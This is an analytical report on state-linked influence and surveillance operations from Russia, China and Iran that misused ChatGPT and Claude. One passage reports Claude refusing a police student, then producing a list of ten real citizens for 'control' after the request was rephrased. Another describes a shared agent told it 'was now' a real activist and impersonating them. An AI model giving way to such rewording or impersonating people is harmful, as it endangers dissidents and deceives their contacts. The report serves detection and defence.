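The International Burke Institute, the supposed expert body in Israel that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, tried to look credible by listing well-known scholars on its website, such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, who had never worked for it. OpenAI examined a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One report called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

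The institute's social media posts got few views, but its actors also worked on Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the users in Russia. They may have been as unaware as Mia Clark's researchers, or fully aware of what they were doing. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute strongly rejected the allegations and said it had chosen Tel Aviv deliberately.

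Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the site of the news agency RIA Novosti, so the former editor did not need to invent an institution to publish them. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated the articles, so a single claim looked as though several newsrooms had confirmed it. The former editor also spread fabricated, defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

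This account was one of four that Anthropic grouped as GTG-24015, all producing material for Russian state media. The outlets were established, but their audiences were not always large. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, though text from another account was broadcast on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

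The ban came at least nine weeks after Moldovans had voted, too late to affect the election. Without Claude's records, an election authority could still have noticed that Sputnik Moldova and RIA Novosti were running the same false claim, and traced it through the outlets that repeated it. But it would not have learned that AI had helped to write the claim.

### Did Prigozhin's old network run both operations?

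Prigozhin's influence business survived his reported death in August 2023 through a successor network, Politology, also known as La Compania. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) describes a February 2026 investigation by journalists and researchers into 74 leaked documents about the network. According to those documents, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken it over. Lautman's summary describes more than 60 Russian operatives who recruited journalists and paid local media to publish stories in Africa and Latin America. Two Russian companies allegedly concealed the SVR's role in the funding.

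The evidence for Politology's role in Bangui is strong. Anthropic believes that the actor was the network's local media coordinator. INPACT had found invoices, tied to a man who coordinated Politology's work in the Central African Republic, showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. It published these findings in July 2026. A tip from INPACT started Anthropic's inquiry, so the two findings are not fully independent, but they rest on different records. Anthropic had the account itself, including contracts and scripts, while INPACT had the invoices.

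Anthropic calls Politology the influence branch of "Africa Corps/Wagner", but Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026) describes the two forces as rivals that had only just agreed how to divide their roles. Wagner was to keep its security and business contracts, and Africa Corps was to reduce its presence in Bangui. The actor drafted statements for spokespeople of the Russian House, a cultural centre that belongs to Wagner's side, according to Africa Intelligence's *Moscow drives recruitment for drone production* (2026). A link to one of these bodies therefore does not by itself establish a link to the others.

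The evidence linking Dark Clark to Politology is much weaker. The actors asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for the story about Milei's dogs and the graffiti in Buenos Aires, both of which investigators had previously linked to Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations, and INPACT's investigation did not connect the invoices to Dark Clark.

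Politology staff might well ask a chatbot what outsiders knew about their employer, especially after the February leak, but a rival contractor or a journalist might ask the same questions. The claims of credit are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they come from people known to have claimed successes that weren't theirs. If they took credit for Politology's work to impress a superior, the claims are evidence against a common organisation. Politology remains a reasonable but unconfirmed lead for Dark Clark.

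No comparable evidence links the Burke Institute or the Moldovan editor to Politology. The Bangui actor worked with Sputnik's African service, and the editor had worked for Sputnik in Moldova, but Sputnik is a large state media brand that many separate Russian projects can use. All four cases originated in Russia and favoured borrowing others' credibility, but different Russian bodies could have adopted that method independently.

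### What people nearby could have noticed

People outside the AI companies saw parts of all these operations, often before the companies reported them. Lupa Media checked the Ecuadorian video about seven months before OpenAI's report. The Bolivian government could establish that the water story was false by asking its own water company. Neither could easily see that the two fakes belonged to one campaign run by an office in Russia.

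A head teacher in Lima who received the emailed instructions about Bandera could have called the education authority on the number listed on its website. The call would have exposed the email as false, and the authority could then have warned every other school. Most schools have no reason to check routine messages, but an instruction to hold an event about a foreign war is unusual enough to check.

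Contacting its listed experts would also have exposed the Burke Institute. At least three were current or former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of the three had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name. It also noted that some of the experts had died before the institute existed. An editor considering one of the institute's articles could have written to the supposed author, or searched for a sentence from the text to see whether it had appeared elsewhere. A single discrepancy would prove little, since real institutes also have outdated staff pages and reprint other people's work with permission.

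Mia Clark's employees had a harder task, because plenty of honest organisations hire researchers remotely, and people may only ever hear from one manager at a small foundation. A new employee can still check whether the organisation is registered anywhere, whether other people remember its director's career, and whether the company paying the salary has any visible connection to the organisation. University departments and professional associations could make the same checks before passing on a job advertisement. Good research by honest colleagues would not have shown whether the organisation was genuine, because this front produced real research.

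In Bangui, the journalists who signed the loyalty contracts had better evidence of foreign control than almost anyone outside the station. They also risked the most by speaking, because they could lose their jobs under the same contracts. INPACT found the trail by other means. The invoices it found show that an investigator, or a government with access to payment records, can sometimes find out who is using an AI model without the provider's help. INPACT has since described drastic measures by Russia to protect its influence operations, which may make this harder, although INPACT learned of those measures from another hack.

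Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that a Central African opposition platform called for an investigation after Anthropic published its findings. The state would have to investigate an operation that promoted its own president, but the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence have their own reason to want an investigation, because someone was forging documents in their names.

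## Chinese state offices that used AI to watch and discredit critics

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user apparently dealt with the police directly, whereas the Russian actors in Bangui and Latin America hid behind other organisations.

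OpenAI described the case in February 2026. The user planned to have fake accounts post negative comments about Takaichi and complain about the cost of living, and to email Japanese politicians about her views on immigration while posing as foreign residents. The campaign would also accuse her of far-right sympathies, stir up anger about American tariffs and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped.

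At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report described a campaign against Takaichi with much the same elements as the earlier plan, except for Inner Mongolia, so the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Editing a report looks like ordinary office work, so such a request is harder to recognise as misuse than a request to plan a smear.

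The user often asked ChatGPT to edit such reports, which used the name "cyber special operations" for covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One report claimed that 300 people in the user's province worked on these campaigns, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, but the staff numbers come only from the user's documents. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and is now OpenAI's principal investigator, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

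The reports also claimed that police teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, propaganda and paperwork, mostly by running open-weight models on their own computers. One monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. When a police force runs a model on its own machines, no outside company has usage records that could show whether such claims are true.

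### Which claims left public traces

OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for signs of what the user had described. Some of the user's claims matched what they found, while others concerned private messages or offline events.

| The user's claim | What investigators found | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operation launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" | Small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, with memes on the plan's themes | Who ran the accounts |
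| It created a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website with personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase as its logo | Whether the user helped to run it |
| It spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on the fake obituaries, and an X account posing as a funeral committee | Whether that X account belonged to the operation |
| It provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies | X had restricted his account by late November 2025 | Whether the complaints caused the restriction, which only X can establish |
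| It impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five copies of Hui Bo's profile, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
| Its staff posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing public | Whether it happened |
| It sent a platform forged documents from a US county court | Nothing public | Which platform received them |

The hashtag is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge, because hardly anybody had seen it when the user put it in a report. An outsider could have read about the website, which OpenAI had exposed in May 2024, and the obituaries, which Voice of America had reported in October 2023.

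Hardly anybody saw the campaign's posts afterwards either. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. According to another update, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms drew over 300 shares or comments. These figures are more believable than the user's boasts because they made the unit look bad.

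Harassment can be effective without a large audience, however. A fake obituary may only need to reach one dissident's parents. The user claimed that some critics had posted less or stopped altogether, and OpenAI took this seriously because the reports also described threats and pressure on families. Hui Bo was still posting at the end of November 2025, as was Li Ying, a dissident with a large following on X as "Teacher Li".

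### The religious affairs office

ChatGPT's role in the Takaichi case was mostly editorial. Anthropic found Chinese actors using Claude for surveillance itself in several operations that it disrupted between January and July 2026.

In one case, a group of Claude accounts compiled files on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. The targets included senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state labels an "evil cult". Some of the targets were private citizens. One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

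One person ran four streams of this work at once. Claude translated and summarised material in several languages, then used it to fill in Chinese-language templates for "personnel research drafts", "clue reports" and daily digests. Each template covered the target's China-related activities, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for weaknesses that officials can exploit. The actor also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

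According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office producing thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include a source for that number, and an "investigation" could be anything from a full dossier to a short form. The saving in labour is plausible even if the number is too high, since language models are good at translating and filling in templates. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

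### Sensitivity scores and a list of ten people

Another operation used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity, changed terms such as "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", and turned the results into briefings for officials. The briefings also listed dissidents and activists as threats to stability, and some recommended measures that only a state could enforce. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran the operation.

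Anthropic linked three more users to local police and state security bodies. Their work was "stability maintenance", the official Chinese term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send its supervisors daily reports on sensitive incidents. The unit tracked Teacher Li, among others.

The second user, a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly stability report. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from taking grievances to higher authorities, summoning them for coercive interviews, and closely monitoring their movements and messages. The ten were real people, and the guidance was specific enough for a police officer to use. The student may have been practising, and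 Anthropic does not report what happened to the people named.

The third user, a local state security bureau, also asked about protests and other events abroad. It requested the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights gathering. The bureau wrote a manual for its method, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual is strong evidence of institutional use, since an official experimenting alone has little need to write one.

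The detailed accounts place the scoring of posts and the choice of people for "control" in separate operations. The contractor's system scored articles and posts, while the student's request produced the list of people. Axios, however, describes the two as steps in one process, and Anthropic's overview mentions them together. Combining them would be easy, but no published case shows that a sensitivity score led the police to a person.

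Another actor, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude analysed messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and picked out people with money problems or relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. It then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The actor wanted information about the new Syrian army's Uyghur units, which China regards as terrorist, so part of this was conventional espionage. But the actor also planned to flood social networks with complaints about Uyghur journalists in exile. Anthropic has only low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security.

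### From proposals to daily use

The Chinese users OpenAI caught in 2025 were mostly still designing or selling such tools. That February, OpenAI reported on a network that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool searched social media for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users claimed their reports had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

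The accounts used ChatGPT to help debug the tool, but the tool did not run on ChatGPT. Its code most often referred to a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had put the tool into use. OpenAI also could not verify the sales claims, but the same accounts had asked ChatGPT to translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, so their interest in protests is at least credible.

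OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes further proposals. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would search six platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when people on a list were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Other users tried to find out who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

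In 2025, OpenAI thought these users were individuals using ChatGPT and saw no sign of large-scale adoption by institutions. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a manual, shared templates and a daily reporting schedule. These findings are consistent with growing institutional use but don't establish it, because the two companies investigated different accounts. Some offices may already have had daily routines in 2025 that OpenAI never saw, particularly if they used Chinese models.

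Users continued to seek help with surveillance proposals in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked for an outline of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The users' vocabulary was typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

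### Private vendors

Many of these users may not have been officials. A separate group in OpenAI's June 2026 report probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The group wrote posts attacking American data centres and tried to harass Teacher Li, although ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The actor in the Syrian case drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at Chinese government bureaus.

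A contractor leaves the client's name out of the AI account, as the vendor in Istanbul did, but official work is harder to disguise than a fake news site because the documents have to suit the office that receives them and tend to contain its templates, terms and categories. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, so users there also have to get round a block. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit point in two of the three stability maintenance cases, which helped to connect those two.

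Vendors elsewhere sell similar products. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or to someone acting for it. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, such as "clerical", "military" or "diaspora", with a confidence rating for each. The system then wrote briefings in formal Arabic that resembled government reports.

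The actor had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had infiltrated private groups or hacked real targets. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T product with similar functions, after finding a brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

### How lawful monitoring differs

In the surveillance cases, the actors asked about named people, supplied social media posts in bulk and wanted the results formatted as an official report. Some added scores for political sensitivity or recommended police measures. Each of these features is common in lawful work. Press offices and embassies produce daily digests of foreign news, companies score posts about their products, and one diligent press officer could read 30 articles a day.

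A police sergeant in Vancouver might ask an AI model where Saturday's march starts, which streets it will use and where it ends, in order to close roads and post officers. The Chinese bureau asked for the same three facts, but it had no role in policing Vancouver and was also compiling profiles of overseas activists. A provider would therefore need to know who was asking, and what else they had asked for, to interpret the question about the route.

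Lawful investigations into named people normally start with a suspected offence, and intrusive steps need permission from a court or a senior officer. Malian law requires a court order to obtain certain records, but a consultant who used Claude to build a Malian surveillance system had it remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The system could then keep the data indefinitely. A dossier alone might come from a legitimate criminal inquiry, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to remove the warrant requirement.

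Academics also collect political posts in bulk. A researcher studying how Chinese officials treat petitioners might have a model score thousands of posts for sensitivity, then publish a chart without any names. But someone investigating the harassment of Uyghur journalists has to record the names of the journalists the fake accounts attacked, when the attacks happened, and what the attackers knew about the journalists' families. That file could closely resemble the attackers' own, but it would not recommend summoning anyone for an interview.

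For this reason, a filter for words such as "Uyghur" or "petition" would catch many of the people who study or resist repression. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, comment on Anthropic's cases in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). They suggest looking for a combination of social media monitoring, location tracking, profiling of personal weaknesses and guesses about political views. This is a better test than keywords, but it would miss the student's list of ten, since Anthropic mentions no location tracking in that case. It could also flag a human rights group tracing who is following its members. Evidence of a planned police measure against someone not suspected of a crime would help to distinguish repression from that kind of defensive work.

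### The same features in democracies

A provider might be tempted to look for this kind of misuse only in authoritarian states. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, tested whether the features that make AI systems useful for repression vary with the type of government. They compared six systems:

- number-plate cameras from the company Flock Safety in the United States
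- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, a model for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang
- Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro

They found no clear divide between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. Systems in both merged data from many sources, had gaps in oversight or relied on safeguards that users could ignore. For example, users of the American cameras have to log a reason for each search, but often write one too vague for an auditor to use.

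The Xinjiang system combined sophisticated cameras with simple rules for deciding whom to detain. Sensitivity scores from a language model could also be crude and still do great harm if the people affected cannot challenge them.

The study does not establish that democracies and autocracies are equally likely to use AI for repression. It covers six systems, chosen because they had enough public documentation in English, and leaves the features that prevent abuse to later research. The clearest political targeting it describes was in Moscow and Xinjiang. By 2022, Moscow police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and they arrested some past protesters before major holidays when no protest was planned. In Xinjiang, officials could record religious practices such as donating to a mosque.

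Outsiders had more power to challenge some of the systems in democracies. Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits found bias and the city's own data showed it performed worse than the existing method. Academics at the University of Essex published a critical review of the London police's facial recognition trials. But the British vans and the American cameras are still spreading despite scrutiny, and the Pentagon and AI companies have disagreed over domestic surveillance in their contracts. A provider that looked only for misuse resembling the Chinese cases could miss a police force in a democracy drawing up its own list of protesters.

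### Who could investigate

A Chinese investigation into these cases would probably fall to the police or state security, the same bodies that apparently ordered or received much of the work. Stability maintenance is official policy, and the cyber police unit was sending its reports to supervisors, so it does not seem to have been hiding misconduct from them. The work also targeted one of the usual ways to complain, because "control" included stopping people from petitioning higher authorities. The authorities might well punish an official for typing internal documents into an American chatbot, but that inquiry would be about the leak and would not help the people on the lists.

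A government accused by other countries can also blame the technology. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* warns that officials could claim that an AI agent acted on its own or that someone had manipulated it. That excuse would be weak in the stability maintenance cases, because the users wrote the instructions and chose the targets, and one office described its method in a manual.

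Other governments have a direct interest when a state targets critics living on their territory. Lawyers call such targeting transnational repression. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, applies the term when states or their proxies use digital technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. The G7 countries recognised transnational repression as a threat to national sovereignty in June 2025, though Tech Policy Press finds their responses fragmented.

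The United States had investigated such a campaign before any AI company published its cases. In 2023 the Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad through fake social media accounts, hacking into their livestreams and recruiting a security engineer at a Western communications company. That same year, Meta used its own records to link the Spamouflage network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Both had identified the kind of actor and many of the methods that OpenAI described in 2026.

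Governments could pursue some of OpenAI's leads in the same way. A county court can check whether a document in its name is genuine, and the platform that received it would have the sender's details. A dissident visited by supposed immigration officials can ask the real agency whether it sent anyone. Japan's government could have found the hashtag against Takaichi only if it had known what to search for, since the posts had almost no readers.

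Independent researchers can connect cases that individual victims would see as isolated. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Citizen Lab's investigations had helped to trigger lawsuits and sanctions. These investigations depend heavily on people coming forward, which is difficult for someone who does not know there is a file on them. Google and Apple warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but a person described in a dossier written by Claude may never have used Claude. The Citizen Lab researchers therefore want AI companies to warn the affected communities in languages they understand and to preserve the evidence.

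These outsiders would have had little chance of finding the ten people marked for "control". The ten live in China, the list was never meant for publication, and the police have no reason to tell them about it. Anthropic learned of the list because the student used an American model. Klein told Axios that some actors have switched to open-source models after running into too many refusals or bans. When that happens, investigators have to rely on leaks, defectors and accounts from people the police have already visited.

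## Iran in 2026: propaganda during a war and a change of leader

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran with airstrikes. An Israeli strike on Tehran that day killed Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader since 1989. The government confirmed his death on 1 March, and an interim council took over. By 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him. Iran was already in crisis when the war began. In January the security forces had killed large numbers of protesters, and the authorities had shut down the internet.

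Both supporters and opponents of the government used American AI models for covert propaganda around this time. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three accounts tied to state propaganda bodies and a separate operation aligned with an exiled opposition group. In October, OpenAI exposed a network in Iran that published articles under the names of invented journalists, in the same report that covered Dark Clark.

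### Three state propaganda offices

Anthropic groups the three state-aligned accounts as GTG-34001. It linked the first to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which sits under the culture ministry and has attachés abroad. It linked the second to the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. It linked the third to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. All three actors tied their work to "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that makes propaganda a religious and strategic duty.

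The actors used Claude to manage propaganda as well as to write it. Claude produced campaign manuals, invented personas, schedules for spreading posts, and databases of targets that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. It also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, which the actors planned to expand to 20. Some of the material attacked Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority.

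The ICCO documents set out a nine-part programme of influence abroad. The actor wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director", so that Iran's case would seem to come from independent voices.

The same set of documents included complete organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. These plans are the closest link between the published cases and the succession, but Anthropic does not date them. Khamenei was 86, so officials had good reason to prepare before 28 February, and they would have needed plans afterwards too. Protocol offices in other countries do similar work. A provider that saw such a plan in January could not have inferred from it that his death was near, and would have learned little about who would succeed him.

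The Mashhad command room ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult"). Dozens of activists in several provinces reissued the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. The network also paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, including some tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects the political system. Anthropic rated the activity Category Three on the Breakout Scale because channels aligned with the Guards carried the material on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, and on other platforms. Since paid and friendly channels distributed much of the material, the rating may overstate how far it spread on its own.

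The Bina official repeatedly had Claude write messages in the voice of a Guards spokesperson. Bina belongs to a different institution from the Guards, and Anthropic treats the messages as a way of making state propaganda look more credible. The Guards may still have asked for them, since press officers routinely draft statements for other people. Someone with access to the Guards' own records could tell whether they did.

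During the war, the same operation attributed false claims to three American research institutes, CSIS, Brookings and RAND. The institutes could have caught this without Anthropic's help, because each knows what it has published. A single false citation could be an honest mistake, since language models sometimes invent sources, but false citations are harder to excuse when they are part of a planned campaign.

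### Hidden locations and named employers

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the actors connected through VPNs and used foreign phone numbers to register and verify their accounts. This made them look foreign, but in their conversations with Claude they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs, and their documents had the institutions' branding in the footers.

They probably did this for practical reasons. A model writes a better ministry plan when the user specifies which ministry it is for, and the finished document needs the right name at the bottom.

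The attribution is convincing because public sources confirmed the roles of people involved, and in the Bina case account data also pointed to the official. Users' claims and footers would be weak evidence on their own, since users can lie to a model and anyone can copy a footer. An outside contractor would also use the client's branding, which may be why Anthropic says only that the actors worked within the institutions or on their behalf.

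A foreign government would have struggled to gather the same evidence. The VPN company may know where a connection came from, and the seller of a phone number may know who bought it, but neither would normally see the conversations. The foreign government could have studied the public channels on Eitaa and perhaps recognised the security services' reports under new names. That would have exposed part of the distribution, but probably not the manuals or the target databases.

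### One agent shared by many people

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually known as the MEK, is an exiled group that opposes both the Islamic Republic and a return of the monarchy. Its political front is the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), whose president is Maryam Rajavi. Anthropic linked an influence operation, GTG-84006, to the two organisations. At least four of its operators worked for official NCRI media outlets.

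They shared an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out long tasks with little supervision. It ran on a platform called Viktor, which gave each workspace its own long-term memory files. A language model does not normally retain earlier conversations, so a platform of this kind supplies stored notes with each new task. These notes included approved sources, banned words, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One actor added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing material in the same style without a person directing every session.

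This arrangement makes access patterns harder to interpret. There was little basis for clustering the accounts, because these actors shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Working hours are also less informative, because an agent can keep running while its users sleep. The workspaces did share a playbook, and a provider can look for the same instructions in separate accounts. Anthropic also found references to a contract, a committee that approved content, and correctors who passed work to managers. It thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control there was.

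Many lawful organisations would look similar. A newspaper might give its staff a shared agent with a style guide, a list of trusted sources and an approval process. But it would not need instructions on avoiding detection, and it would not tell the agent to impersonate a real person.

The MEK-aligned actors had the agent clone an activist's personal Telegram account and read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy the style. They then told it in Persian that it was now that person. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

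The operation collected material from over 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, whom it grouped by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It also analysed about 52,000 archived messages and wrote psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals. Anthropic describes recruitment inside Iran as one of the aims, but does not give a number of recruits or say what they were supposed to do.

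Other parts of the operation were more conventional. The operators animated AI-generated faces to look like ordinary Iranians and had them promote Rajavi's ten-point plan. They ran Instagram accounts whose first posts avoided naming the Mojahedin, and spread a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family, Iran's former royal house. Anthropic rated all this Category Two because the distribution it found was through the group's own media and amplifier accounts. The rating does not measure the danger to the contacts, who could go to prison for a private conversation with the wrong person.

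The activist's friends were best placed to notice the impersonation. They could have called the activist or asked about something that had never appeared in a post. But they had little reason to check when the messages came from what looked like a familiar account, in a familiar style.

### Seven invented journalists

The network that OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines posed as seven freelance journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the actors gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked how well it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the suggested changes and then asked for a covering email to the editor. Honest freelancers use AI in the same way, particularly when they write in a second language.

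One column, by "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was, because it came from a trusted source. PeaceVoice did not know who he was either, and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The deception in such articles was about who was making the arguments, which, as Mina points out, were not necessarily false. A fact-checker could therefore have approved every line without detecting the deception.

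An editor who checked Hoskins's social media accounts might have noticed the locations they showed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X's public information on the account showed a connection through a "West Asia" version of its Android app, while Instagram's placed the account in Iran. An American could have been travelling in the region, so the editor should have phoned Hoskins before deciding on a rejection. Meta had also found the name "Michael Harrison", another of the seven, when it stopped an Iranian influence campaign in March, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Social networks therefore had useful evidence months before OpenAI published its findings.

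The network also posted short comments in Persian and English. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments portrayed the United States as aggressive, Israel as unreliable and Iran as resisting pressure. The network posted more than two dozen series of hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in Britain. Most drew only a few likes, many of them from the network's own accounts. In its internal reports, the network counted the views of the posts it had replied to, which made its comments look far more successful than they were.

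OpenAI rated the comments Category Two and the articles Category Four. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers in August, but that is its potential audience, not the number of people who read the articles.

Iran Journal reports that OpenAI could not say who was behind the campaign and thought it resembled the work of companies that run opinion campaigns for money. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* attributes the campaign to Iran itself, which goes further than the evidence. The misleading statistics fit a contractor trying to please a client, but a government employee might also want to please a superior. The network may have worked for the state, but a location in Iran and a pro-government message do not prove it.

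### What changed with the war

Iranian actors had been using ChatGPT for propaganda since at least 2024. OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024) describes people linked to an Iranian media organisation who used ChatGPT to write and proofread articles. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) covers five accounts used to write posts and articles for two known operations. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes how one of these operations returned and generated batches of short comments, which accounts posing as local residents posted on X. Most of the signs in the 2026 cases were therefore routine.

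| Sign | Before the war | After it began | Lawful use that resembles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles written or edited with AI | Since at least 2024 | More published from March 2026 | A freelancer pitching columns |
| Batches of short comments | By June 2025, on American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics | Mainly on the war | A campaign drafting posts for its supporters |
| Prompts in Persian | By June 2025 | Still in use | Any Persian speaker at work or study |
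| False claims credited to American institutes | No dated example | In a wartime campaign | A student who trusts an invented citation |
| Plans for the leader's funeral | Date unknown | Date unknown | A government protocol office |

The clearest change is in the publication dates of Bogus Bylines. The first known article appeared in July 2025, and articles became more frequent in March 2026, just after the war began. But editors want more columns about Iran during a war there, so the actors may have pitched at the same rate as before and had more articles accepted. OpenAI's usage records could settle this by showing how many drafts the actors worked on each month.

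The series starts in July 2025, the month after an earlier, twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, so even its earliest data do not provide a peacetime baseline.

OpenAI had banned all the network's ChatGPT accounts by August, but the network's latest known article appeared in October. The actors may have already sent finished articles to editors, or they may have moved to another model.

Anthropic's Iranian cases are harder to match to the timing of events. Anthropic disrupted them at some point between December 2025 and August 2026, and it does not report how usage changed around Khamenei's death. Internet shutdowns would distort such figures anyway. A fall in Iranian traffic could mean that people had lost their connections, and the few users still online might include both officials with special access and dissidents using satellite links.

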